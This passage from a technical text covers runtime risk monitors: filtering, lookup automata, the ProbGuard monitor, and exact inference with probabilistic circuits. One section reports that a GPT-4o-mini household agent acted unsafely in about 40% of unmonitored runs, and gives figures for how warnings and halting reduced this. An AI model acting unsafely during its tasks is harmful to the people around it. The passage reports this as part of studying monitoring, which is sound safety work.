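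Filtering is easy if a model has only one of the two kinds of uncertainty. With probabilities alone, the monitor tracks one belief. With nondeterminism alone, it tracks the set of states that agree with the trace and reports the highest risk among them. With both, each way of resolving the nondeterministic choices leads to a different belief, so the monitor has to track a set of beliefs.

In the aircraft example, suppose the perception system reports the vehicle on the right, then in the middle, then on the left. One sequence of choices leads to a belief that the vehicle is almost certainly on the left and the aircraft is in the zone nearest the runway. Another gives a 2.9% probability that the vehicle is in the middle and the aircraft is still one zone further out. The monitor can't discard either belief, because either may become the more dangerous one after later observations.

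A belief's risk is a weighted average of the states' risks, so a belief that is a mixture of other beliefs can never be riskier than all of them. The monitor therefore only needs to track the extreme points of the set, which are the beliefs that are not mixtures of others. But Junges and colleagues construct models with 2*n* + 1 states for which the set has 2ⁿ extreme points. These models have *n* pairs of states, and each pair holds a probability of 1/*n*. The unknown choices determine which state of each pair holds it, and every combination gives a separate extreme point. A monitor for a model with only 61 states may therefore need to track about a billion beliefs.

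Dropping beliefs to save memory can make the monitor underestimate the risk. Junges and colleagues prove that, in some models, each of the exponentially many beliefs can become the most dangerous one, depending on how the trace continues.

Rounding small probabilities to zero is also unsafe. In one of their examples, a belief gives one state a probability of 1/4, and only that state can lead to the next observation. A monitor that has rounded the 1/4 to zero then gives that observation a probability of zero. The resulting error in the risk has no upper bound. Boyen and Koller's theorem does not bound the error here, because the relative entropy is infinite when the approximation gives a possible state zero probability.

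### Unrolling the model along the trace

Junges and colleagues also give an algorithm that takes polynomial time. It builds a new model from the trace and computes the risk in three steps:

1. Copy the model's states once for each observation in the trace, so that every transition leads to the next copy.
2. Redirect every path that contradicts an observation back to the start.
3. From each state in the last copy, add a transition to "harm" with a probability equal to that state's risk, and otherwise to "safe".

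The trace risk is the highest probability of eventually reaching "harm". For the icy road and the trace dry, icy, icy, each attempt ends in harm with probability 0.325, in safety with probability 0.225, and back at the start with probability 0.45. The probability *x* of eventually reaching harm satisfies *x* = 0.325 + 0.45*x*, which gives 13/22 again.

A model checker, a program that computes such probabilities, can find the most dangerous choices by linear programming. It needs to consider only one choice for each state and time step, so it doesn't have to store a belief for every combination of choices. Skurka and colleagues show that the same method works in polynomial time for models that give each transition a range of probabilities.

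The monitoring problem is P-complete, meaning it has a polynomial-time algorithm and is at least as hard as every other problem in P. Complexity theorists believe that adding processors can't dramatically speed up the solution of such problems. Memory use also grows with the length of the trace, whereas a filter for a purely probabilistic model can overwrite its old belief state.

Junges and colleagues timed both methods on one core of a MacBook, with 50 random traces per model and a limit of one second per observation. The table shows how many traces stayed within the limit for 100 observations and, among those traces, the slowest update at the hundredth observation. Filtering here includes removing redundant beliefs, and unrolling uses an exact solver.

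| Model | States | Filtering | Unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, simple sensor | 20,910 | 50 traces, 10 ms | 50 traces, 110 ms |
| Aircraft, sensor with two modes | 41,820 | 0 traces | 50 traces, 330 ms |
| Robot with a battery, sensor with two modes | 90,145 | 50 traces, 230 ms | 50 traces, 170 ms |
| Robot avoiding another with a hidden goal | 377,101 | 50 traces, 20 ms | 49 traces, 60 ms |
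| Robot avoiding another with a limited view | 2,161 | 1 trace, 10 ms | 50 traces, 320 ms |

The smallest model was among the hardest for filtering, and the largest was among the easiest. Difficulty depends mainly on how many states agree with the trace and how strongly the unknown choices affect their probabilities. Removing redundant beliefs was essential, because without it filtering finished none of the 50 traces even on the simpler aircraft model.

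On the larger aircraft model, unrolling stayed within the limit for only 11 of the 50 traces at 500 observations, which would be 50 seconds of operation at ten observations per second. A faster iterative solver handled all 50, but on the smallest model it completed only 36 traces of 100 observations, while the exact solver completed all of them. Junges and colleagues note that improbable traces are numerically difficult for iterative solvers. All of the slowest-case unrolling times in the table would exceed a latency budget of 50 ms.

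### Replacing inference with a lookup table

Engineers can avoid inference at runtime by computing the monitor's response to every trace in advance and encoding the responses as a finite automaton. The automaton has a fixed set of states, some of which raise an alarm, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and observation. After each observation, the monitor looks up one table entry.

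With a threshold of 25%, the icy-road monitor needs only three states, for zero, one, and two or more icy readings since the last dry one. It raises the alarm in the third state. This automaton is correct for traces of any length, because a dry reading resets the risk to zero and each consecutive icy reading raises it, first to 10%, then to 59%, then to 87%, and so on.

Checking whether an automaton is correct is much harder for a larger model. Van der Maas and Junges call a monitor correct if it raises an alarm on every trace whose risk is above the threshold and on none whose risk is below it, up to a maximum length called the horizon. They prove that checking this is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the proof is a trace that the monitor misclassifies. Such a trace is easy to check by computing its risk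 with filtering, but finding one may require searching through exponentially many traces.

The hardness proof turns a logical formula into a hidden Markov model. The model picks one clause at random, and the trace then gives a truth value for each variable. The system ends in the dangerous state if those values make the chosen clause true. The monitor doesn't see which clause the model picked, so the trace risk is the fraction of clauses those values make true. For the three-clause formula used earlier, the trace for "*a* true, *b* false, *c* true" has a risk of 1, and the trace with all variables false has a risk of 2/3. A trace with risk 1 exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

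The same construction shows that finding the riskiest trace is APX-hard. This means it is at least as hard to approximate as any optimisation problem for which a polynomial-time algorithm can always get within some constant factor of the best answer. Unless P = NP, there is therefore a limit to how close a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to get to the maximum risk. Johan Håstad's 2001 result on satisfying as many three-variable clauses as possible implies that, under the same assumption, no such algorithm can always find a trace with at least 90% of the maximum risk.

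These results concern computation before deployment, when a search can take hours. At runtime, the automaton does the same small amount of computation for each observation.

### Learning and verifying automata

Van der Maas and Junges's program, ToVer, builds an automaton using a learning algorithm called L*. L* selects traces, and ToVer uses filtering to check whether each one is above the threshold. Once L* has enough results to construct an automaton, ToVer tests it on up to 200 random traces and then searches exhaustively for a mistake. If the automaton misclassifies a trace, L* uses that trace to construct a new one. The process ends when no mistakes remain.

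The exhaustive search treats the trace as a series of choices, one observation per step, and looks for choices that lead to a missed or false alarm. At each step, the chosen observation must be the same for every hidden state the system might be in. The synthesis tool PAYNT can rule out large groups of traces at once, so ToVer doesn't have to check each one.

The time required varied greatly between models:

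| Model | Horizon | Automaton states | Possible traces | Check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with a battery | 10 | 31 | 10²² | missed alarms | 6 s |
| Robot with a hidden goal | 10 | 257 | 10¹⁸ | false alarms | 4,930 s |
| Snakes and ladders | 16 | 489 | 10¹⁰ | false alarms | 4,854 s |
| Icy road | 10 | 2 | 10⁴ | false alarms | under 1 s |
| Icy road | 25 | 2 | 10¹¹ | false alarms | 1,246 s |

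At a billion traces per second, checking 10²² traces individually would take more than 300,000 years. But the number of traces doesn't predict difficulty well, since the check with the most traces was among the fastest. Horizon length matters more on the icy road, where extending the horizon from 10 to 25 observations increased the time from under a second to about 20 minutes, even though the model has three states and the automaton two.

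For comparison, van der Maas and Junges also trained automata with random testing alone, using up to 100,000 sampled traces per test. The resulting monitors missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks, but none gave false alarms. Random testing tends to overlook improbable traces, just as sampling tends to miss rare harm. Neither method was consistently faster, but the verified automata were usually smaller, sometimes by a factor of five.

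The finished monitors are small enough for simple hardware. One verified automaton for the aircraft has 394 states and 32 possible observations, so its table has 12,608 entries and fits in about 25 kB. Its guarantee covers only ten observations, or one second at ten observations per second. Van der Maas and Junges leave verification for very long or unlimited traces to future work. The automaton also works for only one model and one threshold. An engineer who needs to answer different questions about the same network can instead compile it into a circuit, as described in the next section.

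### Predicting an agent's violations with ProbGuard

ProbGuard, the monitor that warned the household agent about the stove, also does much of its computation in advance. It describes each situation by a few true-or-false conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and treats every combination as a state of a Markov chain. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities from 30 recorded runs per scenario, too few for a formal guarantee on the learned model. The monitor assumes it can read the current state directly, so it doesn't need filtering. In their driving tests, the state came from the car's perception software, whose errors the model didn't represent.

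Many traffic rules have deadlines. For example, a car must start moving within ten seconds of a light turning green if the road is clear. The next step of a Markov chain depends only on its current state, so ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state to track the time left. With ten steps per second, the countdown has 101 values, plus one state for "no deadline running" and one for "rule broken". This can make the chain about 100 times larger, but predicting a violation then only requires computing the probability of reaching "rule broken".

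Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor in seven simulated driving scenarios that ended in a violation, two of them collisions. They also ran it on safe drives to measure false alarms. The monitor raises an alarm when the probability of staying safe falls below a set threshold, so a higher threshold is stricter.

| Threshold | Warning before collisions | Warning before other violations | False-alarm rate on safe drives |
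|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.34 s and 12.57 s | 0.01 to 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.76 s and 23.02 s | 0.01 to 15.84 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 23.87 s and 38.66 s | 0.77 to 21.06 s | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, has little practical value because at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive. The threshold of 0.3 produced no false alarms, but its warnings were sometimes too late, since a car at 50 km/h travels less than five metres in 0.34 seconds. At this threshold, the monitor also raises no alarm until the predicted probability of a violation exceeds 70%.

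The household tests used an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. Without a monitor, it behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of its tasks. With a threshold of 0.9, adding warnings to the agent's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour to 14.1% and task completion to 47.7%. Halting the agent at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10.4% of its tasks.

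In the driving tests, each risk computation averaged about 101 ms, twice a 50 ms latency budget. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues suggest running the monitor once every ten control cycles, which is frequent enough for warnings several seconds ahead but not for emergency braking. For the household agent, computing the probability at each decision took 430 ms. Storing the probability for every state in a table in advance reduced this to 13 ms with 8 states, 28 ms with 16, and just under 50 ms with 32. Each additional true-or-false condition can double the number of states, so the table stays small only if a few conditions are enough to describe the danger.

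## Probabilistic circuits: models built for fast exact inference

A probabilistic circuit represents a distribution as a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. If the circuit follows certain structural rules, a monitor can compute the exact probability of any variable, given any evidence, by running through the sequence twice. One circuit can therefore handle many queries, whereas each automaton in the previous section handles a single query with a single threshold. Engineers either compile a circuit from a Bayesian network or learn one from data, and in both cases they do the heavy computation before deployment.

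The idea of probabilistic circuits predates the term. In *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, Peharz (2026) treats several earlier models, including arithmetic circuits and sum-product networks, as probabilistic circuits that follow different sets of rules.

### Input, sum and product nodes

A circuit is a directed acyclic graph whose nodes compute numbers from the bottom up. It has three kinds of node:

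- An input node contains a distribution over one variable and returns the probability of that variable's value.
- A product node multiplies the values of the nodes directly below it, which are its children.
- A sum node computes a weighted average of its children. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

The top node returns the probability of a complete combination of values. Input nodes can also hold continuous distributions, such as a bell curve for a car's speed, and the circuit then returns a probability density.

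A circuit can represent dependence between variables even though each product node treats its children as independent. For example, a sum node can average one product that describes foggy conditions and another that describes clear ones. Low visibility and missed pedestrians are then correlated, although they are independent within each product. Peharz notes that circuits can represent any distribution in this way, though some distributions would need a circuit too large to use.

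The scope of a node is the set of variables in the input nodes at or below it. Fast marginal queries depend on two rules about scopes:

- **Smoothness:** all the children of a sum node have the same scope.
- **Decomposability:** no two children of a product node share a variable.

### Why one pass is enough for a marginal

A marginal is the sum of the circuit's value over every combination of values of the unobserved variables. The two rules let a program do the summing inside the input nodes instead of evaluating the circuit for each combination.

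Take a sum node S with children N₁, N₂, … and weights *w*₁, *w*₂, …. Let *y* stand for the observed values and *z* for the unobserved ones. The order of additions does not affect the result, so

Σ_*z* S(*y*, *z*) = Σ_*z* Σ_*i* *w*_*i* N_*i*(*y*, *z*) = Σ_*i* *w*_*i* Σ_*z* N_*i*(*y*, *z*).

The marginal of a weighted average is therefore the weighted average of the children's marginals. Now take a product node whose children N and M depend on separate variables *a* and *b*. By the distributive law,

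Σ_*a* Σ_*b* N(*a*) × M(*b*) = (Σ_*a* N(*a*)) × (Σ_*b* M(*b*)),

so the marginal of the product is the product of the marginals. Starting from the top and repeating these two steps moves the additions down until each one reaches an input node. There it covers a single variable, whose probabilities add up to 1. The program can therefore set the input nodes of every unobserved variable to 1 and evaluate the circuit once. The number of steps is proportional to the number of connections in the circuit.

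The distributive law does not apply if the children of a product node share a variable. Suppose a product node in the fog network multiplied the probability of fog or clear air by the probability of a low visibility reading in those conditions. Both children would depend on fog, and summing each one separately would give (0.1 + 0.9) × (0.9 + 0.1) = 1, although the sensor reads low with probability 0.18.

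Smoothness prevents a different error. Suppose a sum node gives equal weight to an input node for fog and an input node for a pedestrian. Over the four combinations of fog and pedestrian, its values add up to 2, but trying to compute that total by setting both inputs to 1 gives 1. Adding nodes for the missing variables easily fixes this. Darwiche (2022) notes in *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* that a program can make any circuit smooth in quadratic time.

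### The fog network as a circuit

The fog-and-pedestrian network from the first section becomes a circuit with 10 input nodes, 6 product nodes and 3 sum nodes. In the formulas below, [fog] is an input that equals 1 if fog is consistent with the query and 0 otherwise. The other bracketed inputs work the same way. V and D are the probabilities of the visibility and detector readings under the stated conditions.

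Top = 0.1 × [fog] × V(fog) × A + 0.9 × [clear] × V(clear) × B

A = 0.05 × [pedestrian] × D(pedestrian, fog) + 0.95 × [none] × D(none, fog)

B = 0.05 × [pedestrian] × D(pedestrian, clear) + 0.95 × [none] × D(none, clear)

Suppose again that visibility is low and the detector is silent. Whether there is fog is unknown, so [fog] and [clear] are both set to 1. The monitor then evaluates the circuit twice. Setting [none] to 0 gives the joint probability of a pedestrian and the evidence, and setting it to 1 gives the probability of the evidence alone.

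| Node | Pedestrian and evidence | Evidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 | 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9225 |
| B | 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 | 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9415 |
| Top | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00189 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9225 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9415 = 0.16776 |

The risk is 0.00189 / 0.16776, or about 1.13%, as before.

Each evaluation takes 14 multiplications and 3 additions for any of the 81 patterns of evidence. If the visibility sensor breaks, the monitor sets V(fog) and V(clear) to 1 and does the same 17 operations, which again gives about 0.31%. Engineers can therefore determine the worst-case number of operations before deployment, which is not possible with rejection sampling or a satisfiability solver. At a billion operations per second, a latency budget of 50 ms allows two evaluations of a circuit with 25 million operations. Actual times also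 depend on how quickly the processor can fetch the circuit from memory.

The inputs can also represent ambiguous readings. Suppose the raw camera image is three times as likely when visibility is low as when it is high. The monitor can weight the two readings three to one instead of choosing between them, so that V(fog) becomes 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.8 and V(clear) becomes 1.2. The risk is then about 0.52%, between the 1.13% for a definite low reading and the 0.13% for a definite high one.

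A second pass, from the top node down to the inputs, gives the probabilities of all the variables at once. It computes the derivative of the top value with respect to each input, which is how fast the top value changes as that input changes. *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Darwiche, 2013; first presented at a conference in 2000) proves that the derivative for each value of a variable is the probability of that value together with the readings of all the other variables. In the fog example, one upward and one downward pass give both the risk of a pedestrian and the probability of fog, which rises from 10% to about 49%.

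For an observed variable, the downward pass gives the probability of its reading given the others. When the detector is silent, a reading of low visibility has a probability of about 18%. A probability near zero might indicate a broken sensor. The same pass also bounds the rounding error, to about one part in ten billion for a circuit with a million operations in double precision.

### Which rules each query needs

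Finding the most probable explanation requires a third rule, **determinism**, under which at most one child of each sum node is above zero for any complete combination of values. The fog circuit satisfies this rule because [fog] and [clear] cannot both be 1 once every variable has a value. A sum with only one nonzero term equals its largest term, so a program can replace every sum with a maximum and find the most probable combination in one pass. For low visibility and a silent detector, this gives 0.084645, the entry for no fog and no pedestrian in the first section's table.

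Without determinism, several parts of a circuit can contribute to the same combination, and the maximum picks only one of them. In a two-variable example from Darwiche's survey, the most likely combination has a total weight of 78, made up of 15 and 63, but the shortcut returns 63. The 2011 paper that introduced sum-product networks used this shortcut on circuits without determinism. Later researchers found the error and proved that finding the most likely combination is hard for such circuits. A monitor that only needs conditional probabilities does not need determinism at runtime, and dropping it can make a circuit exponentially smaller.

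Computing expectations requires only smoothness and decomposability. Each node passes its parent a list of the average values of the variables in its scope. A sum node takes the weighted average of its children's lists, and a product node joins its children's lists into one, since its children have no variables in common. A monitor could use this to compute the expected speed of an approaching car.

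Comparing two distributions requires their circuits to be organised in the same way. **Structured decomposability** means that every product node divides its variables according to a fixed binary tree. If two circuits follow the same tree, a program can multiply them node by node. Multiplying two sum nodes gives a sum over all pairs of their children. Multiplying two product nodes pairs their left children with each other and their right children with each other. If the circuits divided their variables differently, the paired children would not cover the same variables. Each pair of nodes produces at most one new node, so the size of the new circuit is at most roughly the product of the two original sizes.

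A program can use such products to compute the squared distance between two distributions *p* and *q*, Σ*p*² − 2Σ*pq* + Σ*q*². Engineers could use this distance to check whether this year's traffic still resembles the traffic on which they built the monitor. Relative entropy, which appeared in Boyen and Koller's error bound, involves logarithms as well as products. The logarithm of a sum is normally hard to simplify, but in a deterministic circuit it is the logarithm of the one nonzero term. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (2024) works out when the result of one such operation still obeys the rules and can therefore be used as input to another.

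| Query | Smoothness and decomposability | Determinism | Same structure tree | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | needed | – | – | one evaluation |
| Conditional | needed | – | – | two evaluations |
| Most probable explanation | needed | needed | – | one evaluation with maxima |
| Expectation of each variable | needed | – | – | one evaluation with lists of averages |
| Squared distance between two distributions | needed | – | needed | product of the two sizes |
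| Relative entropy between two distributions | needed | needed | needed | product of the two sizes |

Deciding whether the risk exceeds the monitor's threshold is PP-complete for Bayesian networks, but on a circuit it takes two evaluations and a comparison. These results are consistent because evaluation time grows with the circuit's size, and the circuit can be exponentially larger than the network it came from.

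### Compiling a Bayesian network

Darwiche's method starts from the network polynomial, an expression with one term for each complete combination of values. The fog network's polynomial has 16 terms, each the product of four table entries and four inputs that are 0 or 1. The compiler then runs variable elimination with symbols instead of numbers. This groups terms with common factors, as in *ab* + *ac* = *a*(*b* + *c*), and the remaining additions and multiplications form the circuit. According to *Polynomial Semantics of Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024), any circuit that computes this polynomial can answer marginal queries in time proportional to its size, even if it breaks the structural rules.

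For a network of *n* variables and an elimination order of width *w*, the circuit's size is on the order of *n* × exp(*w*), the same growth as for a junction tree. *Learning Arithmetic Circuits* (2012) describes how every junction tree corresponds to a circuit, with a product node for each combination of values in a bag and a sum node for each combination of values of the variables that two neighbouring bags share. Compiling a network this way therefore does not reduce the work at high treewidth. UC Irvine's *Approximate Inference via Compilation to Arithmetic Circuits* (2011) repeats an example from Darwiche's 2003 journal article in which a bag of 40 variables makes this kind of circuit intractable. If the variables are binary, the bag has about a trillion combinations of values.

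Circuits can be far smaller than junction trees when the tables contain many zeros or repeated values. Suppose any of 20 independent faults switches on a warning light. The light's full table has about two million entries. A circuit that checks the faults one at a time needs fewer than 200 connections, because once one fault is present, the light is on regardless of the rest. The circuit for the earlier example of 21 driving modes is also small, with 462 connections for a sum over 21 products of 21 inputs each.

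Repeated values often indicate context-specific independence, where one variable stops affecting another in certain situations. For example, if a camera has lost power, its detector gives the same output whether or not there is fog or a pedestrian, so a single part of the circuit can cover all of those cases.

Chavira and Darwiche (2008), in *On probabilistic inference by weighted model counting*, describe a method that finds such savings automatically:

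1. Translate the network into a logical formula. It has one logical variable for each value of each network variable and one for each table entry. For the fog network, that makes 8 + 16 = 24.
2. Add clauses so that each satisfying assignment corresponds to one complete combination of values. Zeros in the tables become clauses that rule combinations out.
3. Give the logical variable for each table entry a weight equal to its probability. The weight of a satisfying assignment is then the probability of the corresponding combination.
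4. Compile the formula into a circuit and replace "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition.

The compiler in the last step works like a satisfiability solver that records its search. When it tries both values of a variable, it creates a sum node. When the rest of the formula splits into parts that share no variables, it creates a product node. When it reaches a subproblem it has already solved, it reuses the existing node. These rules guarantee that the resulting circuit is deterministic and decomposable.

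Chavira and Darwiche note that standard algorithms, which use only the network's graph, take time exponential in treewidth even in the best case, while their method does so only in the worst case. They report exact inference on many networks with very large treewidth, especially those with many zero probabilities. They could also compile some networks that were otherwise too large by giving the compiler the evidence first.

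*Partition Function Estimation* (2021) compared exact and approximate methods for computing the kind of weighted sum that gives the probability of evidence. The compiler Ace solved more problems than any other method, with loopy belief propagation close behind. Peharz describes a case from cryptography in which compilation had a larger advantage. An attacker infers an encryption chip's secret key from measurements of its power consumption. Researchers had used loopy belief propagation for this inference, and replacing most of it with an exact circuit greatly raised the success rate.

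A monitor with one fixed query may be able to use a specialised circuit. Darwiche's survey describes a recent compiler that takes a list of observed variables and one query variable and produces a circuit for that query alone. The compiler can also leave the probabilities as symbols. If new tests show that a detector misses 45% of pedestrians in fog instead of 40%, engineers can change that number without recompiling. They would have to recompile if the compiler had relied on a probability being zero and it turned out to be positive.

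### What compilation costs and when it fails

A circuit's size usually matters more than the time it takes to build. *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (2026) compares compilers on logical rules that relate at most two objects at a time. A traffic template with a collision variable for each pair of road users has rules of this kind. The table shows the circuit sizes for one family of rules.

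| Objects | The paper's own compiler | d4 | c2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5,222 | 9,554 | 11,854 |
| 10 | 28,466 | 54,907 | 129,822 |
| 12 | 144,998 | 518,491 | 2,450,415 |
| Compilation time for 12 | 0.12 s | 0.76 s | 4.91 s |

All three compilers finished within five seconds, but the largest circuit for 12 objects is 17 times the size of the smallest. A monitor using the largest would need about 17 times as many operations per query. Since compilation happens only once, engineers can try several compilers and keep the smallest circuit. But even with the best compiler, the circuit grows by a factor of 5 from 10 to 12 objects, compared with 19 for the worst.

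Stricter structural rules make compilation harder. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) reports that d4 can compile the rules of 6 × 6 Sudoku, but that no compiler can if the circuit must also have structured decomposability. Even d4 fails on the ordinary 9 × 9 puzzle. A designer who wants to compare distributions may therefore have to accept a much simpler model than a designer who only needs conditional probabilities.

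Models that cover many time steps are another difficult case. *Solving Satisfiability Modulo Counting Exactly with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) compiled 50 probabilistic models and found that compilation added most to the total running time for dynamic Bayesian networks and image segmentation models. Both link many neighbouring variables, like the freeway model in the previous section.

If compilation fails, it normally fails in the laboratory, where engineers can simplify the model, which is safer than a solver missing a deadline on the road. But a monitor that builds a new network for each traffic scene would have to compile it within the latency budget. One alternative is to compile a separate circuit in advance for each number of road users up to some limit. Recompiling does not always help, because some distributions have no small circuit, as the next section explains.

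### Learning a circuit from data

Engineers can avoid compilation by learning a circuit directly from recorded data, which also lets them control its size. *Learning Arithmetic Circuits*, for instance, scores each candidate model by how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for the size of its circuit. The learning algorithm therefore accepts a larger circuit, and slower queries, only if the fit improves enough. Work on learned circuits grew after 2011, when Hoifung Poon and Pedro Domingos introduced sum-product networks, which are smooth and decomposable but usually not deterministic.

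LearnSPN, a standard algorithm from 2013, builds a circuit from the top down. If groups of variables appear independent of one another in the data, it separates them with a product node. Otherwise it clusters the records and joins the clusters with a sum node. It repeats this on each part until only single variables remain. The algorithm never revisits a decision, so an early mistake affects everything below it.

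Many recent circuits use a fixed design called a hidden Chow–Liu tree. An algorithm first links the observed variables into a tree based on how strongly pairs of them depend on each other. It then pairs each observed variable with a hidden variable that has, for example, 100 possible states, and moves the tree's links to the hidden variables. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded data as probable as possible.

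*A Compositional Theory of Curvature in Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) uses this design, with 100 hidden states, on 20 standard datasets with between 16 and 1,556 binary variables. Each link in the tree needs 100 × 100 weights, so the links have between about 150,000 and 15.6 million weights in total. Each evaluation requires one multiplication and one addition per weight. At a billion operations per second, two evaluations take about 0.6 ms for the smallest circuit and 62 ms for the largest, which would slightly exceed a 50 ms budget. Training takes relatively little computing time. The experiments in *Tractable Sharpness-Aware Learning of Probabilistic Circuits* (2025), with similar circuits and some smaller synthetic problems, took about 192 hours of graphics processor time for roughly 700 runs, or about 16 minutes per run.

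Early implementations of circuits ran slowly on graphics processors, which work best on large regular blocks of numbers. Peharz reports that RAT-SPN, a 2020 design, was about 50 times slower than a neural network of similar size. Einsum networks, from the same year, cut this to about five times slower by combining many sum and product nodes into one operation. *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck, 2024) then introduced PyJuice, which trains large circuits 10 to 100 times faster than earlier systems and uses between half and a fifth of the memory. *Speeding up Log-Sum-Exp* (October 2026) made evaluation about 1.7 times faster still on circuits for images with 784 pixels.

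These speeds come from processing hundreds of examples at once, 512 in the October test. A monitor usually has only one set of readings at a time, so its latency may not improve as much. Fast arithmetic can also reduce precision. *Speeding up Log-Sum-Exp* measured an average error of 0.016 in the logarithm of the probability for PyJuice's default mode with 32 hidden states, or about 1.6% in the probability itself. If the two probabilities in a conditional query were off by this much in opposite directions, a risk of 1.13% would come out as about 1.09% or 1.16%. This would rarely affect an alarm, but the answer is no longer strictly exact.

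Learned circuits can now compete with less tractable models on some kinds of data. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) cites a 2026 result in which TabPC, a tree-structured circuit, matched or outperformed diffusion models at generating realistic tabular data, using a fraction of the computation. Diffusion models, the standard method for generating images, do not provide fast exact marginals.

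Circuits can also build on models that engineers already have. Peharz describes a method that turns a decision tree into a circuit. Under certain conditions, the circuit makes exactly the same predictions as the tree when all the inputs are present, but it can handle missing sensor readings and flag improbable ones. In another design, a neural network takes an image as input and sets the weights of a circuit. The circuit gives exact answers about its own variables, but the accuracy of the weights depends on the neural network.

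Darwiche's survey describes circuits with built-in rules that assign zero probability to impossible states, such as a map route with a gap in it, whatever weights the circuits learn. This helps when data are scarce. But if a supposedly impossible situation occurs while a monitor is running, the circuit assigns the evidence zero probability, and the conditional risk becomes 0/0, which is undefined. The monitor needs a separate response for this case, such as slowing down.

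### Searching for better structures with SymCircuit

LearnSPN cannot correct its early decisions, so researchers have looked for other ways to choose a circuit's structure. *SymCircuit* (Ju, 2026) trains a Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to write circuits one symbol at a time. At each step, the program blocks any symbol that would break smoothness or decomposability, so every finished circuit is valid. The network first learns to imitate circuits produced by LearnSPN. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for circuits that give the training data a high probability.

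Most symbols in a circuit follow from earlier ones, so Ju updates the network only on the choice of how many children each sum node has. On a survey dataset with 16 variables, this method tried 120 circuits before surpassing the best result of the version that learned from every symbol, which tried 4,000.

The final circuits were still slightly worse than LearnSPN's. The usual measure is the average natural logarithm of the probability that a circuit gives to each test record, where higher is better:

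| Dataset | Variables | SymCircuit | LearnSPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 16 | −6.105 | −6.093 |
| Plants | 69 | −15.77 | about −12.98 |

On the survey data, SymCircuit's probabilities are typically about 1% lower. On the plants data they are lower by a factor of about 16, although SymCircuit was still improving when Ju stopped training after 25 rounds. Ju also averaged ten circuits for the survey data and attributed 85% of the estimated uncertainty to differences between their structures. Each circuit computes its answers exactly, but the answers can differ considerably between circuits. Part of this difference comes from the training settings, which encourage more variety than the data alone would justify.

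The errors that matter most to a risk monitor can have little effect on a circuit's average score over test records. Suppose a harmful event has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a learned circuit underestimates that probability by a factor of 100. This lowers the average score by less than 0.0005, while SymCircuit and LearnSPN differ by 0.012 on the survey data. Engineers therefore have to test a learned circuit's probabilities for rare harmful events separately.

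## What circuits give up, and other tractable models

A circuit answers a conditional query in two evaluations, so the difficulty of exact inference must lie in the circuit's size. If P ≠ NP, no compiler can quickly turn every Bayesian network into a small circuit. With such a compiler, engineers could compile the network built from a logical formula and evaluate the circuit once to learn whether the formula is satisfiable.

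Even with unlimited compilation time, some Bayesian networks can't be compiled into a small circuit, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The argument and the assumption are the same ones used earlier against small, accurate neural networks for amortized inference.

### A distribution that needs an exponentially large circuit

These arguments concern distributions whose marginals are hard to compute by any method. Martens and Medabalimi (2014), in *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks*, proved without relying on any unproved conjecture that a distribution can have easily computed marginals and still have no small circuit of the usual kind.

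Suppose any two of *m* drones can open a radio link. A spanning tree is a set of links that connects all the drones without forming a loop. The distribution makes every spanning tree equally likely and gives every other set of links probability zero.

Computing a marginal then amounts to counting spanning trees. A theorem by Gustav Kirchhoff reduces this to computing a determinant, a number obtained from a square table by adding and subtracting products of its entries. For four drones, the table has three rows and columns, with 3 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. Its determinant, 16, is the number of spanning trees. Forbidding one link lowers the determinant to 8, so half the trees omit that link, and each link is present with probability 1/2. With *n* possible links, the method takes on the order of *n*^1.19 steps.

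By contrast, a smooth, decomposable circuit with non-negative weights needs more than 2^(*m*/30240) nodes for more than 20 drones. The proof has four steps:

1. A circuit with *s* nodes equals a sum of at most *s*² terms. Each term is a product of two non-negative functions that depend on separate sets of links, and each set contains between one third and two thirds of all the links.
2. Take three drones A, B and C, where the first function depends on links AB and BC and the second on AC. The three links form a loop, so the term must be zero whenever all three are present, because no other term can cancel a positive value. Either the first function is zero whenever AB and BC are present, or the second is zero whenever AC is.
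3. At least *m*³/60 triples of drones impose such a constraint on each term. At most a fraction 2^(−*m*/15120) of spanning trees satisfy all of them.
4. The terms must together cover every spanning tree, so there are at least 2^(*m*/15120) terms, and *s* is at least the square root of that number.

The bound is too weak to affect a real monitor, because it reaches 25 million, roughly the circuit size that a 50 ms budget allows, only at about 743,000 drones. Martens and Medabalimi expect a tighter analysis to greatly lower the constant 30,240. They leave open whether the distributions engineers want to model are hard in the same way.

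They also showed that for some functions of *n* variables, a circuit that reuses results, by letting a node feed more than one other node, needs only on the order of *n*^(4/3) nodes, while one without reuse needs *n*^Ω(log *n*), which grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. (Ω means "at least a constant times".) LearnSPN, the standard learning algorithm from the previous section, builds only circuits without reuse, so it can miss a small circuit even when one exists.

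### The cost of each structural rule

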